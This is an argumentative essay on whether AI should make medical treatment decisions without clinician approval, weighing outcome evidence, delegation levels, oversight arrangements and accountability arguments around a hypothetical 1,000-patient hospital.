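# Better outcomes, less human control: the ethics of letting AI decide medical treatment

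## What changes when a treatment decision passes from doctor to AI

Medical AI summarises records, reads scans, suggests diagnoses, recommends treatments and, in a few settings, changes a patient's dose without anyone's approval. For most of its history it has only advised doctors, who made the decisions, and doctors' organisations want that to continue. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in August 2026 that "physicians have to be in the loop". He was speaking just after a paper in the medical journal JAMA had argued that AI alone will soon give better care than doctors using AI.

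Much of the resistance to medical AI comes from doubt about whether it works. That doubt is reasonable, but better evidence could remove it. Suppose the AI does diagnose and treat patients better than doctors do, so that fewer die or suffer complications. The harder question is what anyone has lost if the doctor then decides less.

A doctor can explain, comfort and notice that a patient is frightened without having the final say over the dose, so patients need not lose this care when an AI decides their treatment. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Wachter (2026) complains that enthusiasts for autonomous AI neglect the many things physicians bring beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. He may well be right, but a reason for doctors to keep the power to decide has to concern the decision itself rather than the other care they provide.

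### Control by whom, and over what

The word "control" covers at least three powers in this debate:

- Clinician control is the clinician's power to make, approve or change a treatment decision for a particular patient.
- Patient control is the patient's power to shape, accept or refuse a treatment decision in the light of their own values.
- System-level oversight is human power over the whole AI service: setting its aims and limits, auditing its results, suspending it.

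Doctors deciding less does not necessarily mean that people have less control. A doctor in the 1950s who chose an operation without consulting the patient kept full control of the decision and left the patient with almost none. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, the medical ethicists Ranisch and Salloch (2026) consider the decline of that paternalism probably the most impressive moral shift in the relationship between patients and physicians.

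Patients can also gain control as clinicians lose it. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) thinks AI could give patients more autonomy. For example, if an AI explains three treatments and their side effects, then starts the one the patient picks, the patient has more say in the decision even though no doctor is involved.

Oversight of an AI system can change independently of a doctor's control over individual treatment decisions. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) distinguishes a clinical loop, in which a professional judges whether an AI's output should inform care, from a governance loop, in which an organisation sets performance standards and monitors results. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that would require hospitals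 to state in writing which version of each AI tool is running, which patients it serves, who may act on its output and who is told about its failures. Those duties would strengthen the hospital's control over the service without giving any doctor more say over an individual patient's dose.

Patients can hand over dose decisions to a program and still choose the target it works towards. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people with type 1 diabetes who had spent eight weeks on an automatic insulin system. Such patients ordinarily estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and tell a pump how much insulin to give. In this system, a sensor measured their glucose, a program on a phone calculated the dose and the pump delivered it. The patients stopped making dose decisions almost entirely. They could still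 set their target glucose level, from 4.4 to 11.0 millimoles per litre, and temporarily increase or decrease delivery. One 46-year-old man adjusted his target until he had only occasional low-glucose episodes, and settled near 6.5.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, because a single label for "autonomy" hides those differences.

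### Five levels of delegation

Some scale is still useful, because "AI in the clinic" can mean anything from a search tool to an unsupervised prescriber. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed one in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026. They apply it to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so the same software can sit at different levels for different jobs. In everyday clinical terms the five levels look like this:

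- A0, informational support. A program condenses a long record into a page before an appointment. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* classes summaries of this sort as low-risk work that is easy to verify and does not directly enable an action.
- A1, advisory decision support. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss a prototype from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctor decides whether to give them.
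- A2, human-confirmed execution. The AI writes out a repeat blood test or a prescription in full, and the order goes nowhere until a clinician has considered that patient's case and approved it. The "AI Resident" that Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes, which prepares low-risk packages of work for a clinician to review, belongs roughly here.
- A3, bounded delegated action. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a smart speaker. Each patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target range for glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reported to the speaker every day, and the software adjusted the insulin dose within those rules. Nobody approved the individual changes.
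- A4, adaptive autonomous management. Imagine a system that looks after someone's high blood pressure for years, orders the tests, switches the drugs and revises its own plan as the patient ages or falls ill with something else.

The levels grade how much an AI is permitted to do, not how intelligent it is. The insulin software in the trial by Nayak and colleagues followed fixed rules from professional guidelines, and the AI part only held the conversation. It still belongs at A3 because the dose changed without a clinician's approval, whereas a far more capable model that drafts orders for signature stays at A2. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also notes that a highly capable system has little delegated authority as long as a clinician must approve what it does. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and think that A1 or A2 may remain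 the right level for some tasks.

The scale also mostly measures the clinician's control and doesn't specify how much say the patient has. Patients in the insulin trial injected themselves, so any of them could have ignored the speaker. A patient at A1 whose doctor follows the software's advice without discussion may have less influence than those patients had.

### Where approval of each case ends

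Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on their scale. At A2 the system begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and at A3 it begins to carry them out without a person authorising each case. Most of the ethical argument concerns the step from A2 to A3, because it changes what happens when the clinician does nothing. Up to A2, a patient whose clinician is busy or asleep gets no treatment from the AI, whereas at A3 the treatment goes ahead. The patient no longer has to wait for a busy doctor, but inattention that used to cause delay can now let an error through.

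Patients lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so, as Habli and colleagues point out, the sepsis adviser might recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician can see is already waterlogged. The clinician's observation can inform the decision at A1 and A2, but at A3 it can do so only if somebody happens to look and is able to step in.

Hybrid care, in which a clinician decides with the AI's advice or reviews each of its decisions, therefore covers A1 and A2. AI-alone care, in which the AI's decision takes effect without a human approving that case, begins at A3. "Delegation" means permitting AI-alone care. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same line, stating that drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously are "not equivalent levels of agency". Engineers drew this line long before language models existed. *Exploring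 trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which a level 5 machine acts only if the user approves, and a level 6 machine acts unless the user vetoes the action within a fixed time.

Under Utah's draft law, according to Nonalgorithmic, "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Giving the clinician only a veto, so that the output goes ahead unless they stop it, does not qualify. Nor does checking a sample, checking afterwards, or confirming only that the system ran or that someone completed the form. Review also does not count if the clinician is too overloaded, hurried or poorly informed to judge the case at hand. The text is only a draft, and the Office has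 asked for comments, but this last exclusion would make A2 unstable, because a hospital could move from A2 to something very like A3 by doubling the number of AI orders in a doctor's queue, without changing the software.

Habli and colleagues had already identified the dilemma that produces this drift. Clinicians who work out their own view of every case gain little from the AI's advice, while those who don't accept it blindly and have less control than they appear to. The dilemma is probably too stark, since a doctor can check some features of a case quickly without redoing all of it. But it does mean that a signature on each order is weak evidence that a person controlled each decision.

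Clinicians can keep some control when they delegate treatment decisions. In the insulin trial, the software adjusted doses within limits that clinicians controlled. It made an average of 7.3 dose changes per patient over eight weeks, or about 117 across the group, compared with 1.6 per patient under usual care. Clinicians could see all the data as it came in, and they intervened once each for four of the 16 patients, three times to change the rules and once to raise a dose.

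Automated systems already make some treatment decisions. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards name automated insulin delivery as the "preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system issue routine prescription refills, according to *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

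### What counts as "better"

The opening question supposed that patients fare better, so it matters how that is measured. A clinical outcome is what happens to the patient, such as death, recovery, side effects or quality of life. A process measure records what was done in care, such as a correct diagnosis or adherence to a guideline. The physician Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that the two can easily diverge. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI adviser improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

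The insulin trial produced mixed evidence because it measured the speed of care, patients' glucose levels and some outcomes that patients feel directly. The software brought patients to the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under usual care. By week eight, 13 of the 16 patients using the software had their fasting glucose under control, compared with 4 of 16 in the other group. Doctors care about glucose chiefly because high levels lead over years to blindness, kidney failure and heart disease, and an eight-week trial of 32 people was too small and short to measure effects on those. Among the outcomes that patients feel, mild low-glucose episodes were about equally common in the two groups (11 and 10), and scores for distress about diabetes fell by 1.9 points with the software and rose by 1.7 without it, on a scale of 20. The trial therefore gives good reason to think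 that frequent automatic adjustment controls glucose better than rare clinic visits do, but it doesn't show that patients live longer or keep their sight.

### Why anyone wants control

Human control over treatment decisions may have instrumental value, meaning it matters for its results, or intrinsic value, meaning it matters for its own sake. The distinction makes little difference while doctors make better decisions than the AI, because both kinds of value are then reasons to leave doctors in charge. Once the AI makes better decisions, only intrinsic value is a reason to keep them in charge.

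Several people interviewed by Lakshman and colleagues worried about handing over control of their insulin. A 33-year-old man said that even people who control their diabetes badly feel that "you don't want to give that control up". By the end of the eight weeks everyone had managed to hand it over, and another participant called the experience "liberating". *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* reports that people who used a similar system in New Zealand were also ambivalent at first. Some overrode it when they had doubts, and later thought the overrides had been counterproductive. On a purely instrumental view, an override that makes glucose worse has no value. On the intrinsic view, patients did lose something by handing over control, though the loss may have been small and well worth accepting. The interviews can't show which view is right, but they suggest that reluctance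 to give up control is partly a matter of trust and fades when the system works.

Ethicists disagree about whether control is valuable in itself, even in the case of patient control, where that claim is most plausible. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* holds that a patient's autonomy has value because people can act effectively only through their own choices, not because it is a good in itself. It still holds that forcing treatment on a competent adult does psychological damage that outweighs even the good of saving their life. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* holds that autonomy has both intrinsic and instrumental value. *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* sets out a position in between, that autonomy may be a component of a good life and not merely a means to one. If so, control is itself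 one of the outcomes, and a hospital that counted deaths and complications but ignored whether patients still had a say would have measured their welfare incompletely.

None of this applies easily to clinician control. A doctor's power over a patient's treatment ordinarily has to be justified by what it does for the patient, so its value looks instrumental. Anyone defending that power against a better-performing AI has to show either that it serves some further good or that the AI's results are worse than they appear.

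### A hospital with 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients each need a treatment decision. The hospital can organise those decisions in three ways, and every wrong decision seriously harms one patient.

| Arrangement | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide alone | 50 |
| Hybrid care: the AI proposes, and a doctor approves or changes each decision | 40 |
| AI-alone care: the AI's decision takes effect without approval of the case | 30 |

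The hospital currently uses hybrid care (level A2). Moving to AI-alone care (level A3) would reduce the number of patients seriously harmed from 40 to 30. These figures count harm to patients, which is an outcome rather than a process measure, and nobody in the story disputes them.

Moving from hybrid care to the AI alone would reduce the number of patients harmed from 40 to 30, but these totals don't show which patients are harmed. The 30 might all be among the 40 whom hybrid care would have harmed. Or they might all be other people, whom a doctor's review would have protected. The case also leaves open whether a patient may refuse AI-alone care, and whether anyone at the hospital could detect a fault in the service and suspend it.

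## The case for letting outcomes decide

People who think outcomes should decide would move the hospital to AI-alone care, because ten fewer patients would be seriously harmed. The most prominent defence of this view is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in JAMA in August 2026. Emanuel is a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser on health policy.

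Emanuel and his co-authors were arguing against doctors' organisations such as the American College of Physicians, which wants AI "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Wachter had predicted in a book that doctors aided by AI would give the best care, and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI alone to give better care than doctors aided by it.

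### The argument in steps

Their argument has four steps:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing out the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
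3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than a doctor and an AI working together.
4. So keeping doctors in the loop to correct the AI will probably make patients' care worse.

According to Axios, the four expect AI that is good enough to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

All four steps are empirical, and none of them says what anyone ought to do. A person can accept that a financial adviser would invest their savings better and still choose to manage the money themselves. But savers risk only their own money, whereas a doctor who insists on deciding is taking risks with someone else's health. To get from the four steps to "we ought to delegate", the argument needs two moral premises:

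5. Medicine exists for the patient's good.
6. A clinician's control over treatment has value only as a means to that good.

If all six hold, hospitals ought to delegate a task wherever AI-alone care gives patients better results.

### Testing the empirical steps

Even opponents accept part of step 1. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a well-prepared set of facts, but doubts that it can do as well with real patients, who may not know which of their symptoms matter. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the four authors themselves acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that in a few recent studies doctors still matched or beat the AI, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. They also make an exception for radiology, according to epocrates'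 *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Topol's objection that the claim "remains unproven" without real-world studies. Emanuel replied that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding those studies back. He may be right, but that only explains why the evidence is missing. The fourth task on the list, prescribing what guidelines recommend, is also only a process measure. The evidence for Step 1 therefore supports a claim about tasks much better than one about what happens to patients.

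In arguing for step 2, the four authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones behind their favourable results. Discounting only the unfavourable results is mostly defensible, although it looks like a double standard. If models keep improving, newer ones probably still do well where older ones did, and may also do well where older ones did not. This reasoning fails only where a newer model has become worse at something, which researchers would have to check task by task.

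Step 3 is the most surprising, since a second reviewer ought to help. Emanuel explained it to Southwick using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 1,000 cases, such an AI makes one mistake. A doctor who reviews them all can correct at most that one, so wrongly overriding two of the 999 correct decisions does more harm than good. If the AI is right in only 900 cases, a doctor who catches half of its 100 mistakes can wrongly override as many as 49 correct decisions and still leave patients better off.

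So step 3 becomes more plausible as the AI becomes more accurate, but it also depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add. Showing that the AI is better than the doctor isn't enough to establish it. The four authors rely here on experiments, including a meta-analysis of 106 comparisons of people, AI and the two combined, and on the history of chess. According to Medical Economics, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. So for up to 20 years, adding a human partner may still have improved the play of a machine that could already beat the best human. Medicine could have a similar period, and a hospital that removed its doctors at the start of it would harm patients.

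### Testing the moral premises

Hardly anyone rejects premise 5. Whyte, of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which is "an art". That doesn't count against the premise, because doctors practise the art for their patients' sake. The premise is also compatible with the view that a patient's good includes having a say in treatment, because someone who judges by outcomes can count having a say as one of them.

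Many doctors seem to reject premise 6. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 doctors, 65.8% said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's clinical efficacy. The question forced them to choose between the two, and some may have doubted that a model's efficacy in tests would carry over to their patients, which would be an instrumental reason for keeping control. But taken at face value, the answer is hard to defend to a patient. If one surgeon has twice the complication rate of a colleague who is free to operate, nobody thinks the first has a claim to keep the patient because operating matters to them. Doctors would have a stronger case if they named another good that their control serves, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

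Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, consider a program that detects cancer cells with a 92% success rate, better than human pathologists. They argue that this better detection matters most from a patient's perspective, provided that the program learned from women of diverse ages and races. They consider two common worries insignificant from that perspective: that nobody can see how the program reaches its answer, and that staff will rely on it too much. They still want people with expertise in AI to evaluate the results.

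The argument for judging by outcomes is persuasive for reading slides, where a cell either is cancerous or isn't. Even there, the success rate has to count false alarms, because a program that called every slide cancerous would miss no cancers. The argument is less persuasive for treatment. One patient may reasonably want to live as long as possible, while another with the same tumour may just as reasonably prefer a shorter life without chemotherapy, so nobody can calculate a success rate without first asking them what they want.

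### How often doctors get it wrong

Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely heavily on how many mistakes doctors make now. In a reply that Wachter published in September 2026, they say doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. The figure comes from *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, by Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), and covers American adults treated outside hospital. It includes correct but late diagnoses, because the researchers counted every missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis.

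Almost all of the estimate comes from visits to primary care doctors in two large health systems in 2006 and 2007. A computer search flagged suspicious visits, such as those followed by an unplanned hospital stay within two weeks. Reviewers then read samples of the flagged and unflagged records, and found 13 errors in 614 unflagged visits. Unflagged visits made up more than nine-tenths of all visits, so those 13 errors, once scaled up, account for about 80% of the national estimate. Each one represents roughly 700,000 Americans, and finding five more or five fewer would have changed the estimate by about 3.7 million.

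The estimate is therefore rough, but probably not too high. Singh and colleagues think it is too low, because some errors don't show up in medical records. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports a higher rate in England, with missed opportunities in 89 of 2,057 general practice consultations (4.3%), compared with about 2.4% of visits in the American data.

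Later writers have sometimes overstated the harm. Singh and colleagues estimated that about half of the errors had the potential to cause severe harm, but warned that not all of the patients affected would suffer it. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* cites this estimate but describes nearly half of the errors as "causing serious harm". The English reviewers judged actual harm, and concluded that 37% of the missed opportunities had led to avoidable moderate or severe harm.

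Emanuel and Baker-Butler also write that 15% to 35% of older Americans living outside institutions receive drugs that the American Geriatrics Society lists as inappropriate at their age. The study they cite, *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults* by Davidoff, Miller and colleagues, gives higher numbers. The researchers examined prescriptions from 2006 to 2010 and found that 42.6% of older people who took any prescription drug had received at least one on the list. The share fell to 30.7% once they allowed for exceptions, such as drugs that are a problem only in long-term use. But only 6.6% of all prescriptions were inappropriate by this narrower definition, and the list covers drugs that are "potentially" inappropriate, so the study measured prescribing rather than injury. Ordinary software can also check prescriptions against a list while a doctor remains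 in charge.

These figures show a lot of room for improvement. They don't show that an AI would make fewer errors with the same patients. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose, and that the comparison still needs those data. Better reasoning also wouldn't prevent every error. In England, 48% of the missed opportunities involved a failure to follow up or keep track of diagnostic information. An AI might do this work well too, but the five tasks in the JAMA essay don't include it.

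### The comparison with self-driving cars

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare a doctor who supervises an AI to a person driving a car with automatic safety features. In their reply to Wachter, they write that such cars still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Switching to Waymo's cars would therefore cut deaths by about 41%.

The evidence on crashes favours Waymo even more strongly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of the company, compared crashes serious enough for a police report. TechSpot reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. According to The Drive, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that a study by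 Waymo's own employees found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

Deaths are harder to compare because fatal crashes are so rare. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* notes that one would not necessarily expect any in Waymo's first 100 million miles, so a precise percentage for deaths is probably a projection rather than a count. Waymo has compared its cars with newer human-driven ones, which is close to the comparison Emanuel and Baker-Butler want, but it measured insurance claims rather than deaths. The claim that driverless taxis are safer is well supported, though the 70% figure is much less certain.

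*AI vs. Human Drivers*, by Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who turned the crash data into a moral argument. Researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo, and the surgeon thinks driverless cars have reached that point. But researchers can do this only because they have been counting what happens to people in both groups, and medical AI lacks that kind of record. Waymo's data comes from real roads, whereas most of the evidence in the JAMA essay comes from simulated patients. Crashes are also obvious at once, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. According to KevinMD (2026), the physician Wachter draws a different lesson from Waymo, seeing it as a model of "incremental trust" that could help medical AI avoid a catastrophic setback.

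Good results have not made driverless cars popular. In a poll by The Argument, 41% of respondents wanted their city to ban them and 28% wanted to allow them. Emanuel expects the same reaction in medicine, and told Southwick that people forgive "death by human" more readily than "death by machine". If only outcomes count, a death is equally bad whether a person or a machine caused it, so that preference matters only through its effects, for instance if distrust keeps sick people away from the clinic.

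### Patients who have no doctor

Many people can't see a doctor in time, or at all, so for them the alternative to AI is no care. Next Big Idea Club's *The A.I. Will See You Now* describes doctors as scarce and medical schools as not training them fast enough. In the survey on drug prescription, 66.9% of doctors thought AI would make access to healthcare fairer.

An AI can help patients who can't get an appointment even if it is worse than a doctor. Suppose that 100 people near the hypothetical hospital can't get an appointment, and that 20 of them will come to serious harm without treatment. An AI that seriously harmed 10 of the 100 would be twice as dangerous as the hospital's doctors, who harm 5 in 100 when they decide alone, but 10 fewer people would come to serious harm than if all 100 went untreated. The argument from access therefore doesn't depend on the disputed claims that AI surpasses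 doctors or hybrid care. It also counts against mandatory review, because if a doctor has to approve every decision, the service can treat only as many patients as its doctors have time for.

This argument is probably the strongest one for delegation today, but it covers fewer cases than the JAMA essay does. It supports AI-alone care only where no doctor is available, so a health system that could afford doctors can't use it to justify dismissing them. The AI also has to do better than no care at all, which isn't guaranteed for illnesses that clear up untreated or for drugs with dangerous side effects. Some patients without a doctor also lack a laboratory or a pharmacy, and an AI's diagnostic skill can't make up for that.

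### Who is making the argument

Two of the four authors stand to gain if hospitals accept their conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care provider, and has said that its mission was to prove AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, as Medical Economics reports.

These interests don't make the argument wrong, and readers can judge the two moral premises for themselves. The interests matter more for the empirical steps, where readers depend on the authors to choose and weigh the studies fairly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the two without a stake in Curai, say they reviewed the literature together. Even so, someone with nothing to gain should check decisions such as setting aside the 83-study meta-analysis. That person shouldn't come from the American Medical Association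 either, since its members' income and authority depend on the answer.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad is less troubled by the conflict of interest, because most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That doesn't show the problem is harmless, only that it is common, and Prasad would be glad to see an independent rebuttal printed beside every such article. Prasad finds it "absolutely possible" that AI will make some decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who override it will make results worse. Patients will still need comfort, but Prasad estimates that talking about the end of life takes perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and thinks a nurse or a palliative care doctor could often do it. However, Prasad says only that the thesis could be true, and sees little use in arguing about forecasts when doctors could be debating what to do in clinic tomorrow.

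### What the view recommends for the hospital

Step 4 is true by stipulation in the hypothetical hospital. Together with the two moral premises, it implies that the hospital ought to delegate, even if the 30 patients harmed under AI-alone care are entirely different people from the 40 harmed under hybrid care. As long as nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed, every patient's risk falls from 4% to 3%, and each has a reason to prefer the change.

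If the hospital can tell in advance, the recommendation changes. Suppose that 100 of the patients have rare diseases that the AI handles badly.

| Patients | Harmed under hybrid care | Harmed under AI-alone care |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with rare diseases | 5 | 12 |
| 900 others | 35 | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 30 |

AI-alone care still harms fewer patients in total, but it more than doubles the risk for people with rare diseases. Keeping hybrid care for them and delegating the rest to the AI gives the best result, with 23 patients harmed overall. Someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore want doctors to keep control wherever it has been shown to help. If better training for reviewers brought the total harmed under hybrid care below that of the alternatives, that person should want every decision returned to hybrid care. Premises 5 and 6 concern only the clinician's control, so the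 hospital could accept the whole argument and still allow a patient to refuse AI-alone care.

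## The case for keeping clinicians in charge

In the hypothetical hospital, keeping doctors in charge leads to one extra serious injury for every 100 patients. Anyone who defends clinician control there has to name a benefit of having doctors decide that is worth a serious injury to one patient in every 100.

The American Medical Association (AMA) made its own case in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), which lists five "enduring responsibilities" of doctors: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession, which includes training its next generation. This position is more flexible than the slogan about keeping physicians in the loop, because the AMA doesn't aim to preserve every task that doctors perform today. It wants doctors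 to help work out which responsibilities technology can safely support. The AMA also holds that doctors remain responsible for making decisions that fit each patient, but it doesn't specify whether this means approving every dose.

A companion document, the AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, calls for doctors' expertise to be focused where human interaction and judgement deliver "the greatest value". If a doctor's approval makes results worse, that standard seems to favour delegation, and neither document says what evidence would settle this. The organisers had also decided part of the answer beforehand. The agenda for a May 2026 meeting, published by the Digital Medicine Society (2026), called for participants to articulate doctors' "non-delegable responsibilities" and clarify how clinical judgement and accountability "remain central". The framework is therefore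 a good guide to what organised medicine wants, but it is weak evidence that patients need it.

Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would say no today, but their answer would probably depend on whether the AI or a clinician was more likely to save them. The hospital's patients know that the AI is more likely to do so.

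### Judgement when there is no correct answer

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made a fuller case in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records, but they think deciding what to do next is a different kind of problem. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and nobody can look up the correct answer. Guidelines rest on trials, but patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trials didn't measure. Parsons and Rodman conclude that departing from the technically correct answer is "often good medicine".

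Clinicians are right that guidelines written for a single disease often don't fit patients with several conditions. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, note that more than four in ten people over 60 live with several long-term conditions, and that trials typically exclude such patients. They interviewed 20 British clinicians, most of them general practitioners, and 13 said that treating these patients often means working outside such guidelines. One said "There is no answer there" about trying to weigh depression against kidney failure in a ten-minute appointment.

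Following each guideline more faithfully could make things worse for a patient with depression and failing kidneys. This is a problem for the JAMA essay, which counts prescribing by the guidelines among AI's strengths.

That doesn't mean a doctor should decide, because if the trials left these patients out, doctors lack the missing evidence too. A doctor fills the gap with training and memories of similar patients, whereas a program could learn from the records of many thousands. Cooper and colleagues studied reactions to a planned tool of this sort, which would use existing health records to identify the best treatment options for someone with several conditions. The clinicians typically expected AI tools to make decisions safer and better. Their condition for accepting the tool was that an experienced human make the final decision, but the interviews didn't test whether this would help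 patients.

"No correct answer" can mean that nobody knows which treatment will work best. In that case, whoever predicts better should decide, and that may be the AI. It can also mean that the best treatment depends on what the patient cares about. Then the patient has the authority, and the doctor's only role is to find out what the patient wants and carry it out. In both cases, the doctor's own preference carries no weight. Even when several treatments are acceptable, many others can be wrong, such as a drug that would destroy the patient's remaining kidney function.

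Departing from a guideline is sometimes also bad medicine. Some doctors do it after thinking hard about the patient, and others because they haven't read the latest version. Some of the potentially inappropriate prescriptions that Davidoff and colleagues counted were probably thoughtful exceptions and others mistakes, but the count alone doesn't show which were which.

For the hospital, the argument from judgement can justify extra harm only if the figures leave out something that matters. The total of 40 injuries already reflects both the injuries that good departures prevent and those that bad ones cause. But suppose the AI gives 60 patients a treatment that is safe but doesn't suit their lives, such as a drug that makes a lorry driver too drowsy to work, while doctors make this mistake with only 20. The hospital would then have to weigh 40 extra unsuitable treatments against ten serious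 injuries, and it might reasonably choose the doctors if losing a job is bad enough. It could first try having the AI ask patients what they do for a living.

### A doctor who has to answer for the result

Parsons and Rodman's main argument is about accountability. They see the clinician's lasting role as taking on the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the results. Someone who knows they will have to answer for a decision weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and a doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

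"Differently" could mean better or worse. If Parsons and Rodman mean better, they are making a testable claim about results. Researchers might compare injuries among patients whose doctors will follow them for years with injuries among equally ill patients whose doctors will never see them again.

It isn't obvious what they would find. Having something to lose makes people careful, but part of that care goes into protecting themselves. A surgeon who will have to face the family may avoid a risky operation even when it offers the best chance, because a death on the operating table looks like the surgeon's fault and a death from the disease doesn't. A doctor who wants to stay on good terms with a patient may prescribe the antibiotic that the patient demands. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, points out that patients, clinicians, insurers and governments have never wanted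 quite the same things, and that the gaps widened once someone other than the patient was paying. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, meaning that a person who acts for someone else also has interests of their own. A surgeon paid for each operation has a stake in the decision, but it differs from the patient's stake. (An AI may have nothing to lose, but the company selling it does, so delegation doesn't remove the problem either.)

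If accountability makes the hospital's doctors more careful, the figure of 40 patients harmed under hybrid care already reflects the injuries they prevented. So the argument from ownership, as a claim about results, can't justify harm to any of the ten extra patients.

Parsons and Rodman can also be read as saying that an injured patient has a right to a person who made the decision, can explain it, and will admit it if it was a mistake. When a doctor departs from the guideline, they write, "someone must answer for that deviation". Injury rates could not refute this claim about what patients are owed, and many people who have been through a medical error would probably agree that having such a person matters.

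But having someone answer for a decision mostly benefits patients for whom it turned out badly, so the hospital would be injuring ten more people so that all 40 could have a doctor to answer to them. Most patients, if asked beforehand, would presumably rather lower their chance of being injured. A patient who cares a great deal about having a responsible doctor could reasonably accept a 4% risk instead of a 3% one. That is a good reason for the hospital to offer such patients a doctor's decision, but it doesn't justify imposing the extra risk on everyone else.

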